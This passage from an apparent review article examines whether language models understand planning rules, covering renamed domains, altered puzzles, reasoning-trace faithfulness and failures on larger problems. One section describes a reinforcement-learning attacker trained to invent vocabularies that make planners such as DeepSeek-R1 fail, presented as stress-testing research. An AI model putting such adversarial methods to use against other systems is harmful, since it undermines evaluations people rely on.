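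Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 solved almost the same number of problems with ordinary names, 161 and 157. With random strings as names, they solved 142 and 93. A good score with ordinary names is therefore a poor guide to how much a model depends on them.

These results are hard to reconcile with approximate retrieval as Kambhampati's group first described it. If Gemini 3.1 Pro planned by recalling text about sandwiches and lifts, it should have done very badly once they were renamed. A weaker form of the hypothesis is still possible, in which the model recalls a method instead of particular wording. Gemini's reasoning traces give this some support, because they show it recognising four of the eight disguised domains. But to produce a valid plan, the model still has to apply the method to new objects, using actions with unfamiliar names, without taking an illegal step.

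### Replacing the names by degrees

Most renaming experiments replace either all the names or none. But Debnath and colleagues replaced 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the names of actions and facts in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless tokens. They tested Qwen 2.5-72B, a non-reasoning model that Alibaba released in 2024.

| Share of names replaced | Problems solved (of 40) | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
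|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 67.5% | 52–80% |
| 25% | 25 | 62.5% | 47–76% |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5% | 33–63% |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5% | 24–53% |
| 100% | 16 | 40.0% | 26–55% |

Success falls as the level of disguise increases, but with 40 problems, only the drop from the lowest level to the highest means much. That drop is about 2.6 standard errors by the same rough check as before, while the results at 75% and 100% disguise differ by one problem.

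Qwen always answered, and Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole decline to malformed actions and to actions whose preconditions did not hold. A malformed action may only mean that the model miscopied a meaningless name. The checker also rejected any action that used a name from outside the renamed vocabulary, so Qwen would have failed even if it had written "pick-up" at the right moment. An action with an unmet precondition is more relevant to understanding, because it suggests that the model had lost track of the state or the rule. The experiment would give more direct evidence about whether Qwen understood the rules if it counted the two kinds of error separately.

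The test also gave Qwen little room to reason. The researchers asked it to work through the changes of state but return only the final actions, and they capped its output at 2,048 tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes). Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning sometimes reached 65,536 tokens on the disguised problems in the study by Corrêa and colleagues. The two experiments are therefore hard to compare, but both indicate that names matter. The results from Debnath and colleagues also suggest that the effect is gradual, since Qwen did not suddenly stop planning when the text stopped looking like Blocksworld.

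### Names chosen to cause failure

In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (November 2026) searched for names that were as difficult as possible, not just unfamiliar, like random strings. They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to invent vocabularies, and rewarded it when a reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.2, failed to plan with the new names. They gave it extra reward for names far in meaning from the originals. A conventional solver checked that each renamed problem still had a solution.

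They tried the results on DeepSeek-R1 and on OpenAI's o4-mini, both from 2025, with 250 problems for each kind of name. (None of the renaming experiments in this section includes a model newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro.) These are the Blocksworld scores with a single attempt and no examples:

| Model | Ordinary names | Random English words | Deceptive names from an untrained attacker | Names from the trained attacker |
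|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 55% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 72% | 40% |

The trained attacker's names sharply lowered DeepSeek-R1's score. They lowered o4-mini's score little more than random words had, and o4-mini scored much higher with names that a language model had merely tried to make deceptive. So names don't have a single order of difficulty, and a model's score under one disguise only roughly predicts its score under another. The attacker lowered both models' scores more in a simpler task, in which an agent on a grid must fetch a key and unlock a door. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 83% to 14% and o4-mini from 93% to 16%.

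Obadinma and Zhu also let each model try up to three times, with a checker's comments after every failure. On Blocksworld with the trained attacker's names, DeepSeek-R1 rose from 33% to 76%, but o4-mini only from 40% to 44%. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, three would give about 70% for DeepSeek-R1 and 78% for o4-mini. DeepSeek-R1 gained slightly more than that, so its failures look like slips that another attempt could avoid. o4-mini kept failing the same problems despite the checker's comments, as a model would if it had misread the rules and kept to its misreading. It may also just be bad at using feedback. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because o4-mini had almost no failures to repair with ordinary names.

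Obadinma and Zhu also ran a translation test. GPT-4 had been given a dictionary in its test, but they asked DeepSeek-R1 to write one by working out the ordinary meaning of each strange name from the task description. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged whether each guess captured the original function. DeepSeek-R1 recovered most of the meanings, and it did so about as well for vocabularies in which it had failed to solve the problems as for those in which it had succeeded. When the researchers rewrote the problems using its translations, it solved most of them. They report this mainly for a task that involves walking to a given object on a grid. The results for Blocksworld and for o4-mini were similar, with somewhat more errors in the dictionary.

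They conclude that the models understand the domain but plan badly in it. Part of this is well supported. The description contained enough information to recover the meanings, and DeepSeek-R1 could extract it when asked, so a failed plan doesn't prove that the model couldn't understand the rules. But a model could guess that "feast" stands for unstacking without knowing everything that unstacking requires and changes. It could recognise a famous puzzle, or get help from the English sentences around the names, which the renaming left unchanged.

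The difference from GPT-4's results is probably due as much to the design of the tests as to the models. GPT-4 had to use two vocabularies throughout a single answer. DeepSeek-R1 wrote its dictionary in one step and planned in another, using ordinary words throughout. Obadinma and Zhu suggest that models may struggle to interpret a domain and plan in it at the same time, and the results of both tests are consistent with that.

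### Blocks turned into a graph

A disguise can also replace the whole story. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) rewrote Blocksworld as a task about editing a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows. The table becomes the root node, each block becomes a node, and an arrow from one block's node to another's means the second block sits on the first. The hand becomes a "transfer node" that can hold one block. Picking up a block from the table becomes detaching a leaf, a node with no arrows leaving it, from the root. Each Blocksworld action has a counterpart in the graph task, so the two tasks have the same solutions.

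They gave both versions to Gemini 3 Pro and steadily increased the number of blocks mentioned in the goal. In the ordinary version, the model solved problems with more than 100 such blocks. It also solved large problems in the graph version, but it began to fail occasionally at around 90 blocks, earlier than in the ordinary version, and failed consistently after 150.

The experiment makes it unlikely that Gemini's success at this scale depended on the words usually used for Blocksworld. Bohnet and colleagues also read the result as genuine reasoning about structure, since without words such as "stack" and "table" Gemini could no longer draw on what it knew about towers. That is only partly true, because "attach", "detach" and "leaf" are meaningful words that describe the actions accurately, and programmers often write about detaching leaves from trees. The experiment changed the format of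 the prompt as well, but it replaced one familiar vocabulary with another, so it is a gentler test than random strings.

### The same accuracy at a higher price

Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, did a renaming experiment with proofs from the Natural Number Game, a teaching game in which players build up the arithmetic of whole numbers from a few axioms. Players write their proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks each step. Each step may use only a limited set of moves and facts the player has already proved, so a proof resembles a plan whose goal is the theorem.

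Li took 68 theorems from the game and scrambled the names of all definitions, operators, axioms and theorems at five levels, from a few altered characters to complete gibberish. Five models attempted each theorem five times at every level and with the original names. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Li classes as general-purpose models, became significantly less accurate. The three that Li classes as reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and the specialised DeepSeek-Prover-V2) did not.

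Li concludes that the reasoning models maintained their accuracy, which is slightly too strong for GPT-5. A test of whether its accuracy varied between the levels by more than chance gave a p-value of 0.086, meaning that variation at least that large would occur about 9% of the time if the names had no effect. This is weak evidence of an effect, and it falls short of showing that there is none. The p-values for DeepSeek-R1 (0.16) and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (0.31) give less reason to doubt Li's conclusion. The scrambled game also keeps the structure of ordinary arithmetic, so a model might have recognised it, although Li found no answer that mentioned the original terms or the standard axioms by name.

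All five models took significantly longer with scrambled names, and the planning experiments show the same pattern. When Valmeekam and colleagues replaced the names in the logistics problems with random strings, o1-preview's average time rose from 84 to 167 seconds. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro used substantially more reasoning tokens on the disguised problems and sometimes reached its token limit. A model can therefore score nearly the same on both versions but need much more reasoning for the disguised one, and Gemini's score might well have dropped further with a tighter limit.

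The outputs are longer partly because a random string takes more tokens to write than a short English word. Obadinma and Zhu's random English words largely avoid this problem, since they are not much longer than the names they replace. DeepSeek-R1's average output on Blocksworld still grew from about 14,000 tokens with ordinary names to 26,000 with random words and 31,000 with the trained attacker's names. The model's success rate also fell, so the extra reasoning did not fully make up for the change in names.

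## Recognising a disguised domain, and being misled by a familiar one

Some of the extra reasoning on renamed problems goes into working out what the problem is. When random strings replaced every name in Sokoban, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised in its reasoning traces that the rules described pushing boxes around a grid, and named the game. It could then translate the problem into familiar terms and use whatever it had learned about Sokoban in training.

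Corrêa and colleagues searched the traces for moments when a model recognised a disguised domain, and found that recognition depended on the domain. Gemini consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

### How much recognition helped Gemini 3.1 Pro

When random strings replaced the original names, Gemini's score fell by seven problems both in the domains it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in the four it never identified (from 141 to 134). If its success under random strings came from recognition, the score should have fallen much more in the four unidentified domains. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that recalling known domains cannot fully explain the model's ability. The 134 problems solved in unidentified domains are good evidence for this, since they make up more than half of everything Gemini solved under random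 strings.

The equal losses are weaker evidence that recognition made no difference. The standard error of the difference between them is about 12 problems if one treats the two versions as independent samples, and nearly 5 even if only 22 results changed, the fewest possible. Recognition could therefore have helped Gemini solve ten more problems without producing a clear difference in these totals.

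The two groups also differ in how much renaming hurts other models. The table gives each model's score with ordinary names and then with random strings, grouped by whether Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the domain:

| Model | Four recognised domains | Share lost | Four unrecognised domains | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 | 7% | 141 → 134 | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 105 → 91 | 13% | 128 → 112 | 13% |
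| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63 → 56 | 11% | 98 → 86 | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 | 41% | 132 → 109 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 → 12 | 76% | 107 → 81 | 24% |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 lost far more performance in the domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised than in those it didn't. The recognised domains may be harder to work in under strange names, partly because the other group includes the repetitive Childsnack and Spanner. Gemini may have avoided a similar loss because it recognised the domains, or because it handles strange names better everywhere, and the totals fit both explanations.

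Recognition also raises the problem of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test material or something close to it. The problems and the strings were new, so Gemini is very unlikely to have memorised the plans. It could still have learned the domains, which are public, and the usual ways of solving them. In Blocksworld, for example, its traces often follow the textbook method of moving every block to the table first. But exposure doesn't guarantee recognition. Gemini never named Miconic or Rovers, though both have been public for more than twenty years.

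### When the disguise itself is familiar

Recognition seems to have mattered much more for QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model that Alibaba released in 2025. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, gave it Blocksworld problems with four blocks, in the ordinary words and in 20 replacement vocabularies. These are some of the results:

| Vocabulary | Names for "pick up" and "put down" | Problems solved |
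|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | pick up, put down | 96% |
| Random strings | tltezi, jchntg | 65% |
| Standard Mystery words | attack, succumb | 33% |
| Invented words | flixate, grample | 29% |
| Words with roughly opposite meanings | release, grasp | 7% |
| Gardening words | plant, harvest | 5% |

When the names were replaced with random strings, QwQ-32B identified the task as Blocksworld in its trace, matched the strings to the ordinary actions and finished in about 2,000 tokens. Its successful solutions in the Mystery vocabularies typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens. Kharlapenko and colleagues infer that the model's training data included some version of Mystery Blocksworld.

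The result for invented words makes this more plausible. "Flixate" and "tltezi" are both meaningless, and the rules are the same in both versions. If QwQ-32B had identified Blocksworld from the rules alone, it should have done about as well with either. PlanBench has a public version with random strings, so QwQ-32B may have recognised the domain from the look of the strings, which were meant to prevent recall. Even if it did, it still failed about a third of the random-string problems, compared with 4% under ordinary names.

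The low scores at the bottom of the table come from gardening words, which are unfamiliar in a blocks problem but form a coherent story of their own. Planting and harvesting have a natural order that has nothing to do with blocks. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that such connected words make it harder for the model to set their usual meanings aside.

Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, measured both recognition and performance in games. They disguised tic-tac-toe as a game in which two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers can be arranged in a three-by-three square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, so the game is equivalent to tic-tac-toe. A harder version adds 5 to every number and makes the target 30.

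In that harder version, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in only 26% of its traces but chose a best possible move 99% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B named the game more often, in 54% of its traces, but chose a best move only 78% of the time. Rada and Lisý point out that both recognition figures are minimums, because a model can recognise a game without writing its name. They also worked from summaries of the traces, which could omit a passing remark. Gemini 3.1 Pro may likewise have recognised the four planning domains it never named.

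### Is recognition a shortcut or a kind of understanding?

Recognising a disguised domain is arguably a shortcut because it defeats the purpose of the disguise. A model that identifies Sokoban and then uses what it already learned about the game may make little use of the rules in the prompt. It needs only enough of them to identify the game, and a grid with something to push might be enough. McDermott disguised his logistics problems in 1998 to detect much the same shortcut.

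However, when random strings replace words like "box", a model can recognise Sokoban only by noticing how the preconditions and effects fit together, for example that one action moves two things at once and needs an empty cell beyond the second. To use this, it must also work out which string corresponds to which action or fact. In mathematics, seeing that a new problem is an old one in disguise usually counts as insight, and few people would say that a tic-tac-toe player who recognised the number game as tic-tac-toe had failed to understand it.

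Both arguments are right about some cases. If a model matches every precondition and effect to its counterpart in the known domain, it has shown that it knows what each action requires and changes, which is what understanding the domain means here. If it matches a few striking features and assumes the rest, it has made a good guess. Both kinds of match produce the same plans when the disguised domain is a faithful copy, so renaming alone cannot distinguish them. A test can do so by using a domain that resembles a familiar one but differs in a rule, since the guess will then be wrong.

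### Familiar problems with a changed condition

Most experiments of this kind use puzzles and mathematics. For *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered well-known problems so that the usual solution no longer applied. They had a language model propose five changes to each of 220 competition-level mathematics problems, and 84 of the altered problems passed checks by another model and a human expert. They added 80 puzzles, based on ten classic ones, in which a small edit makes the answer easy.

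In a well-known puzzle, the number of rabbits follows the Fibonacci sequence as they breed. One variant makes the first pair "permanently infertile", so the number never changes. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and produced the Fibonacci sequence. Another problem included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem. The model treated the statement as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

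Jang and colleagues compared models that reason at length with counterparts that do not, in some cases the same model with its reasoning switched on or off. They also wanted to separate misreading a condition from ignoring it. Another language model therefore read the first 15 paragraphs of each answer and judged whether the solver had taken in the conditions. The table gives results for the altered puzzles, without long reasoning before each arrow and with it after:

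| Models | Correct, all attempts | Correct, when the conditions were taken in |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 68% → 37% | 74% → 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off → on | 73% → 53% | 80% → 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 54% → 51% | 66% → 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off → on | 66% → 66% | 70% → 69% |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 30% → 38% | 41% → 39% |

Jang and colleagues emphasise the right-hand column, in which the reasoning models usually do worse, but that column can exaggerate the difference. DeepSeek-V3 took in the conditions in 80% of its attempts and R1 in 97%, so R1's figure probably includes harder cases that V3's leaves out. Over all attempts, the two are only three points apart, and QwQ-32B scores higher than its counterpart. The results for Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are harder to explain this way, because long reasoning lowered their scores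 on both measures.

A further experiment suggests that the reasoning itself is part of the problem. When the researchers cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens, its score on altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 30% to 51%. On the original problems, the same limit lowered its score from 73% to 29%. More reasoning helped the model reach the familiar solution, even when that solution was wrong for the altered problem.

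Someone who types out a famous puzzle with one odd word may well have misremembered it, and Jang and colleagues accept that suspecting a mistake isn't wrong in itself. They told Qwen3-32B that the problem had no typing errors and that it should follow the instructions as written. Three versions of this hint raised its score on the altered AIME problems to between 36% and 43%, about half its score on the originals. Suspicion of a mistake is therefore unlikely to fully explain the lower score on the altered problems.

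### Removing the familiar wording

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) combined a changed condition with changed wording. It took 97 famous puzzles and made each one trivial with a small edit. One original puzzle has an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The chameleons can never all become the same colour, though proving it takes some ingenuity. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all end up maroon.

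OpenAI's o1 correctly answered that the altered version was possible, but it reached that answer by adapting the proof for the original and never mentioned the obvious pairing. Other answers were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 94% of the original puzzles and 63% of the trivial ones. OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 solved 88% and 74%.

For 64 of the trivial puzzles, the researchers then wrote a version with the same logic in a new setting. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch teams. All nine models they tested did better on the new versions than on the trivial puzzles in their famous wording, by 5 to 19 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 55% to 66% and DeepSeek-R1 from 67% to 73%. Each gain amounts to only a few puzzles, and the new versions may have been a little clearer, but the gains were consistent across models. Models usually do worse when researchers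 rename a planning domain, so whether familiar wording helps or hurts depends on whether the familiar solution applies.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions, where they often repeated the memorised solution. All the models in these puzzle experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and in the study by Malek and colleagues, the newer models' performance dropped less.

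### Changing the rules of a planning domain

Puzzles with a changed condition are only a rough guide to how models handle planning domains, because a planning prompt can state every rule exactly, which gives a model less reason to guess what the writer meant. The 2025 study *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* is a closer guide because it adds restrictions to Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld problems. One example forbids a particular action on objects 1 and 2, which in effect gives the action a precondition that fails for that pair.

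The example also shows how easily such a test can fail to measure whether a model has taken in the new rule. Objects 1 and 2 are not stacked together in the starting state or the goal. A model that ignored the rule, put every block on the table and then built the required towers would never break the rule, so its plan would pass.

Loosening a rule has the same weakness. If a block no longer had to be clear to be picked up, every old plan would still be valid, and a model could pass by reciting one. To catch recitation, an experimenter has to tighten a precondition or change an effect so that the usual plan fails but another works. Limiting the table to three blocks would often do this. The experimenter could then test whether recognition gets in the way by giving the same altered rules under both familiar and random names. A model that relies on a loose resemblance to ordinary Blocksworld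 should do worse with the familiar names.

### How far to trust the traces

Much of this evidence depends on reading what models write before they answer. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that this is a mistake. They object even to the term "reasoning trace", because it implies that the text resembles the steps a person would take and so shows how the model reached its answer.

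The main experimental support comes from the same group. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example included a trace of the steps that A\*, a standard search algorithm, took to find the path. Because A\* follows exact rules, a program could check every step in the traces the trained models wrote.

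Correct paths sometimes came after faulty traces. A model trained on open, cave-like mazes found a valid path in 56% of new mazes of that kind, and 81% of those successes had a fully valid trace. After reinforcement learning, it found a valid path in 89% of the mazes, but only 43% of those successes had a valid trace.

The researchers then gave each training maze the trace from a different maze. The resulting model wrote traces unrelated to the problem it was given, yet it still found a path in 89% of the mazes, without any reinforcement learning. A model trained on paths alone found no paths in cave-like mazes, though it had been trained on a different type of maze. So a trace can improve a model's answers even if it doesn't mean what it appears to mean.

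This is strong evidence against taking traces at face value, but it doesn't show that the traces of large reasoning models are meaningless. The check was strict, since one illegal step among hundreds made a trace invalid. The small models had also never learned ordinary language, and the researchers had trained some of them on irrelevant traces. Valmeekam and colleagues found largely similar results when they trained an existing 8-billion-parameter model further on the mazes. They consider the same check nearly impossible for a model like DeepSeek-R1, whose traces are long and in everyday language.

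*State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning tokens play an important part in producing the answer, and that people can sometimes read them as logical steps, but that they don't faithfully explain the computation behind them. QwQ-32B's behaviour fits this view. When its traces identified Blocksworld, they were far shorter, and its success rate was about twice its rate with the standard Mystery words. This would be unlikely if the text had nothing to do with how the model solved the problem.

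A reasoning trace is therefore better evidence for some claims than for others. If a model names Sokoban after seeing only random strings, it must have picked up something about the structure, because it would be very unlikely to produce the name by luck. A model that doesn't name the domain may still have recognised it. A model may also restate a rule correctly and then fail to apply it, as the model did with the infertile rabbits.

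## Longer problems with the same rules

An experimenter can also keep the names and make the problems bigger. A Blocksworld problem with fifty blocks has the same four actions as one with three, and each action has the same preconditions and effects. If a model solves the small problems but fails the large ones, it probably couldn't find a plan, lost track of the state or reached its output limit. Ignorance of the rules is an unlikely cause, since the model applied the same rules correctly in the small problems.

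This reasoning assumes that the small problems test every rule. If all the blocks start on the table, for example, a model can reach the goal without unstacking anything, so it could solve hundreds of such problems without knowing what unstacking requires.

### From 40 steps to 1,729

In 2024, o1-preview seemed limited to fairly short plans. Valmeekam and colleagues tested it on 110 Blocksworld problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and needed 20 to 40 steps. It solved 26, about a quarter, and most of those needed fewer than 28 steps.

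Later models solved much longer problems. When Corrêa and colleagues tested models without tools, the strongest ones wrote several valid plans of more than 200 steps. GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729 steps in Miconic, where a lift carries passengers between floors. A model that made random errors, on average once every thousand steps, would complete a plan that long less than one time in five.

A long plan isn't always hard to find, though. Passengers in a lift don't get in one another's way, so a solver can fetch and deliver them one by one with almost no search. GPT-5's long plan is good evidence that it can keep track of a state, but weak evidence that it can search. In Sokoban, where one wrong push can make the goal unreachable, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved only 15 of 45 problems.

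Smaller models still fail on much shorter problems. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* that Gemini 3 Flash solved at most 20% of Blocksworld problems with 30 blocks, although it could accurately translate problems with 100 blocks into PDDL for a conventional planner.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known experiment on problem size is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. It used four puzzles that an experimenter can enlarge without touching the rules:

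| Puzzle | Task and main rule | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, n discs | Move the stack to another peg; no disc may go on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers | Swap the two colours along a line; checkers only move forwards, by sliding or by jumping over one of the other colour | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing, n actors and their n agents | Cross in a small boat; no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is present | 11 for three pairs |
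| Blocks World, n blocks | Rearrange stacks by moving top blocks | Grows roughly in line with n |

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each problem size, and a simulator checked every move. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

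On the smallest puzzles, the non-reasoning models did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, every model's success rate fell to almost zero, which the researchers call a collapse. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight discs, which take 127 and 255 moves. Near the point of collapse, they began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

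The researchers then added an algorithm to the prompt for two of the puzzles, and the models' accuracy collapsed at about the same sizes as before. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble both finding a strategy and carrying out its steps. This is persuasive for the Tower of Hanoi, because the algorithm determines every move. But the Checker Jumping algorithm only tries each legal move and backtracks from dead ends, so a model that followed it would still have had to search for the solution.

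With 10 discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake, but with 12 it failed before move 50. The shortest solution for 12 discs begins with the entire shortest solution for 10, because freeing the largest disc requires moving the other 11 to the spare peg, which starts with moving 10 to the target peg. If Claude was following the shortest solution in both puzzles, it failed with 12 discs on a move that it made correctly with 10. Neither the rules nor the difficulty of that move can explain this, so the size of the whole task must have changed how Claude approached it.

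### Did the models run out of room?

Shojaee and colleagues read the collapse as a limit on reasoning. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Anthropic's Claude Opus largely wrote, blames the length of the answers. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens can hold a solution for at most 12 or 13 discs. Lawsen concedes that the models failed well before that, but argues that they cut their answers short because they predicted that the full answers would be too long. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

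In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models made wrong moves long before they could have reached the limit on output length. With eight discs, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255. This rules out the limit itself as the cause, but Lawsen could still be partly right, since a model that expects a very long answer may work less carefully from the start. Claude's earlier failure with 12 discs would fit that.

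In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether the length of a single answer explains the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more discs, so answer length can't be the whole explanation.

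They also had two copies of the model take turns. This pair began to struggle at only four discs, but in most trials it made no illegal moves. It went back and forth between positions without getting closer to the goal. This looks like a failure of planning rather than of following the rules.

### River crossings that nobody could solve

The models did worst at River Crossing, where they rarely made more than five valid moves. Shojaee and colleagues originally included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that held three. Lawsen pointed out that these have no solution, so the simulator marked models as wrong whatever they answered. He added that models got no credit for recognising this, but didn't report how often they did. They may have done so only rarely, because when Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 unsolvable Blocksworld problems, it identified 27 as unsolvable and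 wrote a full plan for 54.

Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles and kept their conclusion, because most of the models had already collapsed at three pairs. But Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs and reliably solved 100 pairs when the boat held four. It had the most difficulty with five pairs and a boat that held three. They conclude that difficulty depends more on a puzzle's structure than on its size, so their replication supports the reported collapse on the Tower of Hanoi but not a general limit on reasoning about large puzzles.

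The contrast arises because couples can stay together when the boat holds four. Two couples cross and one brings the boat back, repeatedly. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings, and no actor is ever without their own agent. With five pairs and three seats, couples have to separate, and the solver must check the rule at every crossing. The 197-crossing plan is therefore weaker evidence that a model understands the rule than a correct plan for five pairs would be.

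### The ban on tools

The models in Apple's experiment had to write out every move and couldn't run programs. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, argue that this tests carrying out a tedious procedure rather than problem-solving. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed to solve the river crossing with five pairs and a three-person boat, and it declared some solvable puzzles logically impossible. With Python, it solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and a four-person boat. Its first strategy failed when it ran a simulation, so it switched to moving pairs together. GPT-4o had the same tools but submitted an invalid plan. Lawsen similarly reports that several models could write a correct program for a Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, though he ran few trials.

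Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data, so a correct program would be weak evidence that a model understands the problem. They compare tool use to a student using software in an exam on integration. The comparison is fair for the Tower of Hanoi, a standard programming exercise. But a failed list of moves doesn't prove that the model lacks the method either. The 20-pair crossing is also a poor demonstration of what tools add, since Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the 100-pair version without tools.

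### Does a sudden collapse mean anything?

Khan and colleagues also object that small errors add up, so a model with 99.99% accuracy per move would complete a 13-disc puzzle only 44% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's answers by having it choose the most likely token at every point, and it collapsed no later than it had with random sampling. That doesn't answer the objection, because a model can make mistakes without randomness.

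Still, a constant error rate doesn't fit the results well. If models made one mistake in every 40 moves, as the eight-disc results suggest, they would solve a little under half of the five-disc puzzles, which take 31 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, again found sharp falls in accuracy, this time on nine puzzles and in models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They expected genuine reasoning to decline gradually and took the sudden falls as a sign of brittle shortcuts. But a steep fall alone can't show whether a model is reasoning, because in the Tower of Hanoi each extra disc doubles the number of moves, so even a constant error rate produces one. A solver that is right 99.9% of the time on each move would succeed on 77% of puzzles with 8 discs, 36% with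 10 and under 2% with 12.

### Which steps go wrong

Some later work looks at individual steps instead of whole plans. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models a complete strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and asked for both the next move and the resulting position. This separates choosing a move from updating the state. In one version, each request gave only the current position and asked for one step, so the model didn't have to keep track of earlier moves.

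In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's errors were rare and fairly evenly spread, and mostly came from choosing the wrong move. When it made an error in Checker Jumping, it had usually chosen the right move but written down the wrong resulting position. It made almost no errors on most steps, but got a few steps wrong more than half the time. Its typical mistake was to leave a red checker out of a long row of red ones, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one.

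Pushkin and Abbé tried to remove these errors by asking for each step repeatedly until one answer led by three votes. They also tried LEAD, a method that has the model predict eight steps ahead when its answers disagree, and then combines predictions from overlapping sequences. These are the shares of Checker Jumping puzzles that GPT-5.2 solved:

| Checkers of each colour | Fewest moves | Single steps with voting | LEAD |
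|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

GPT-5.2 did perfectly with 14 checkers of each colour and failed completely with 15, which would be very strange if the cause were length or ignorance of the rules. The pattern would make sense if the model consistently miscounts in a few particular positions, since voting can't correct a mistake that most of the votes share. Looking further ahead often corrects such mistakes, and with that help GPT-5.2 solved puzzles of more than 300 moves under the same rules. Its earlier failures are therefore poor evidence that it didn't know the rules.

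### One box in a corridor

Miscounting also seems to explain most of the failures in *SokoBench* (2026), by Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, which reduces Sokoban to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box between them. The solution is to keep moving in the same direction, but a model must give exactly the right number of moves. The 80 maps cover corridors from 5 to 100 squares long, each in four orientations.

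DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and the open model GPT-oss 120B each tried every map eight times. They did well on short corridors, but their accuracy fell steadily once the solution needed more than about 25 moves, and they failed almost completely on the longest corridors. Unlike the models in Apple's study, they wrote more as the problems grew. In long corridors they often repeated the same step in their reasoning until they reached the 32,768-token limit.

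Some answers would have put the player on the goal square, where the box should be. Monti and colleagues take this as a sign that the models don't follow the rules. But a model that knew the rules could have given the same answers by miscounting and adding one move too many.

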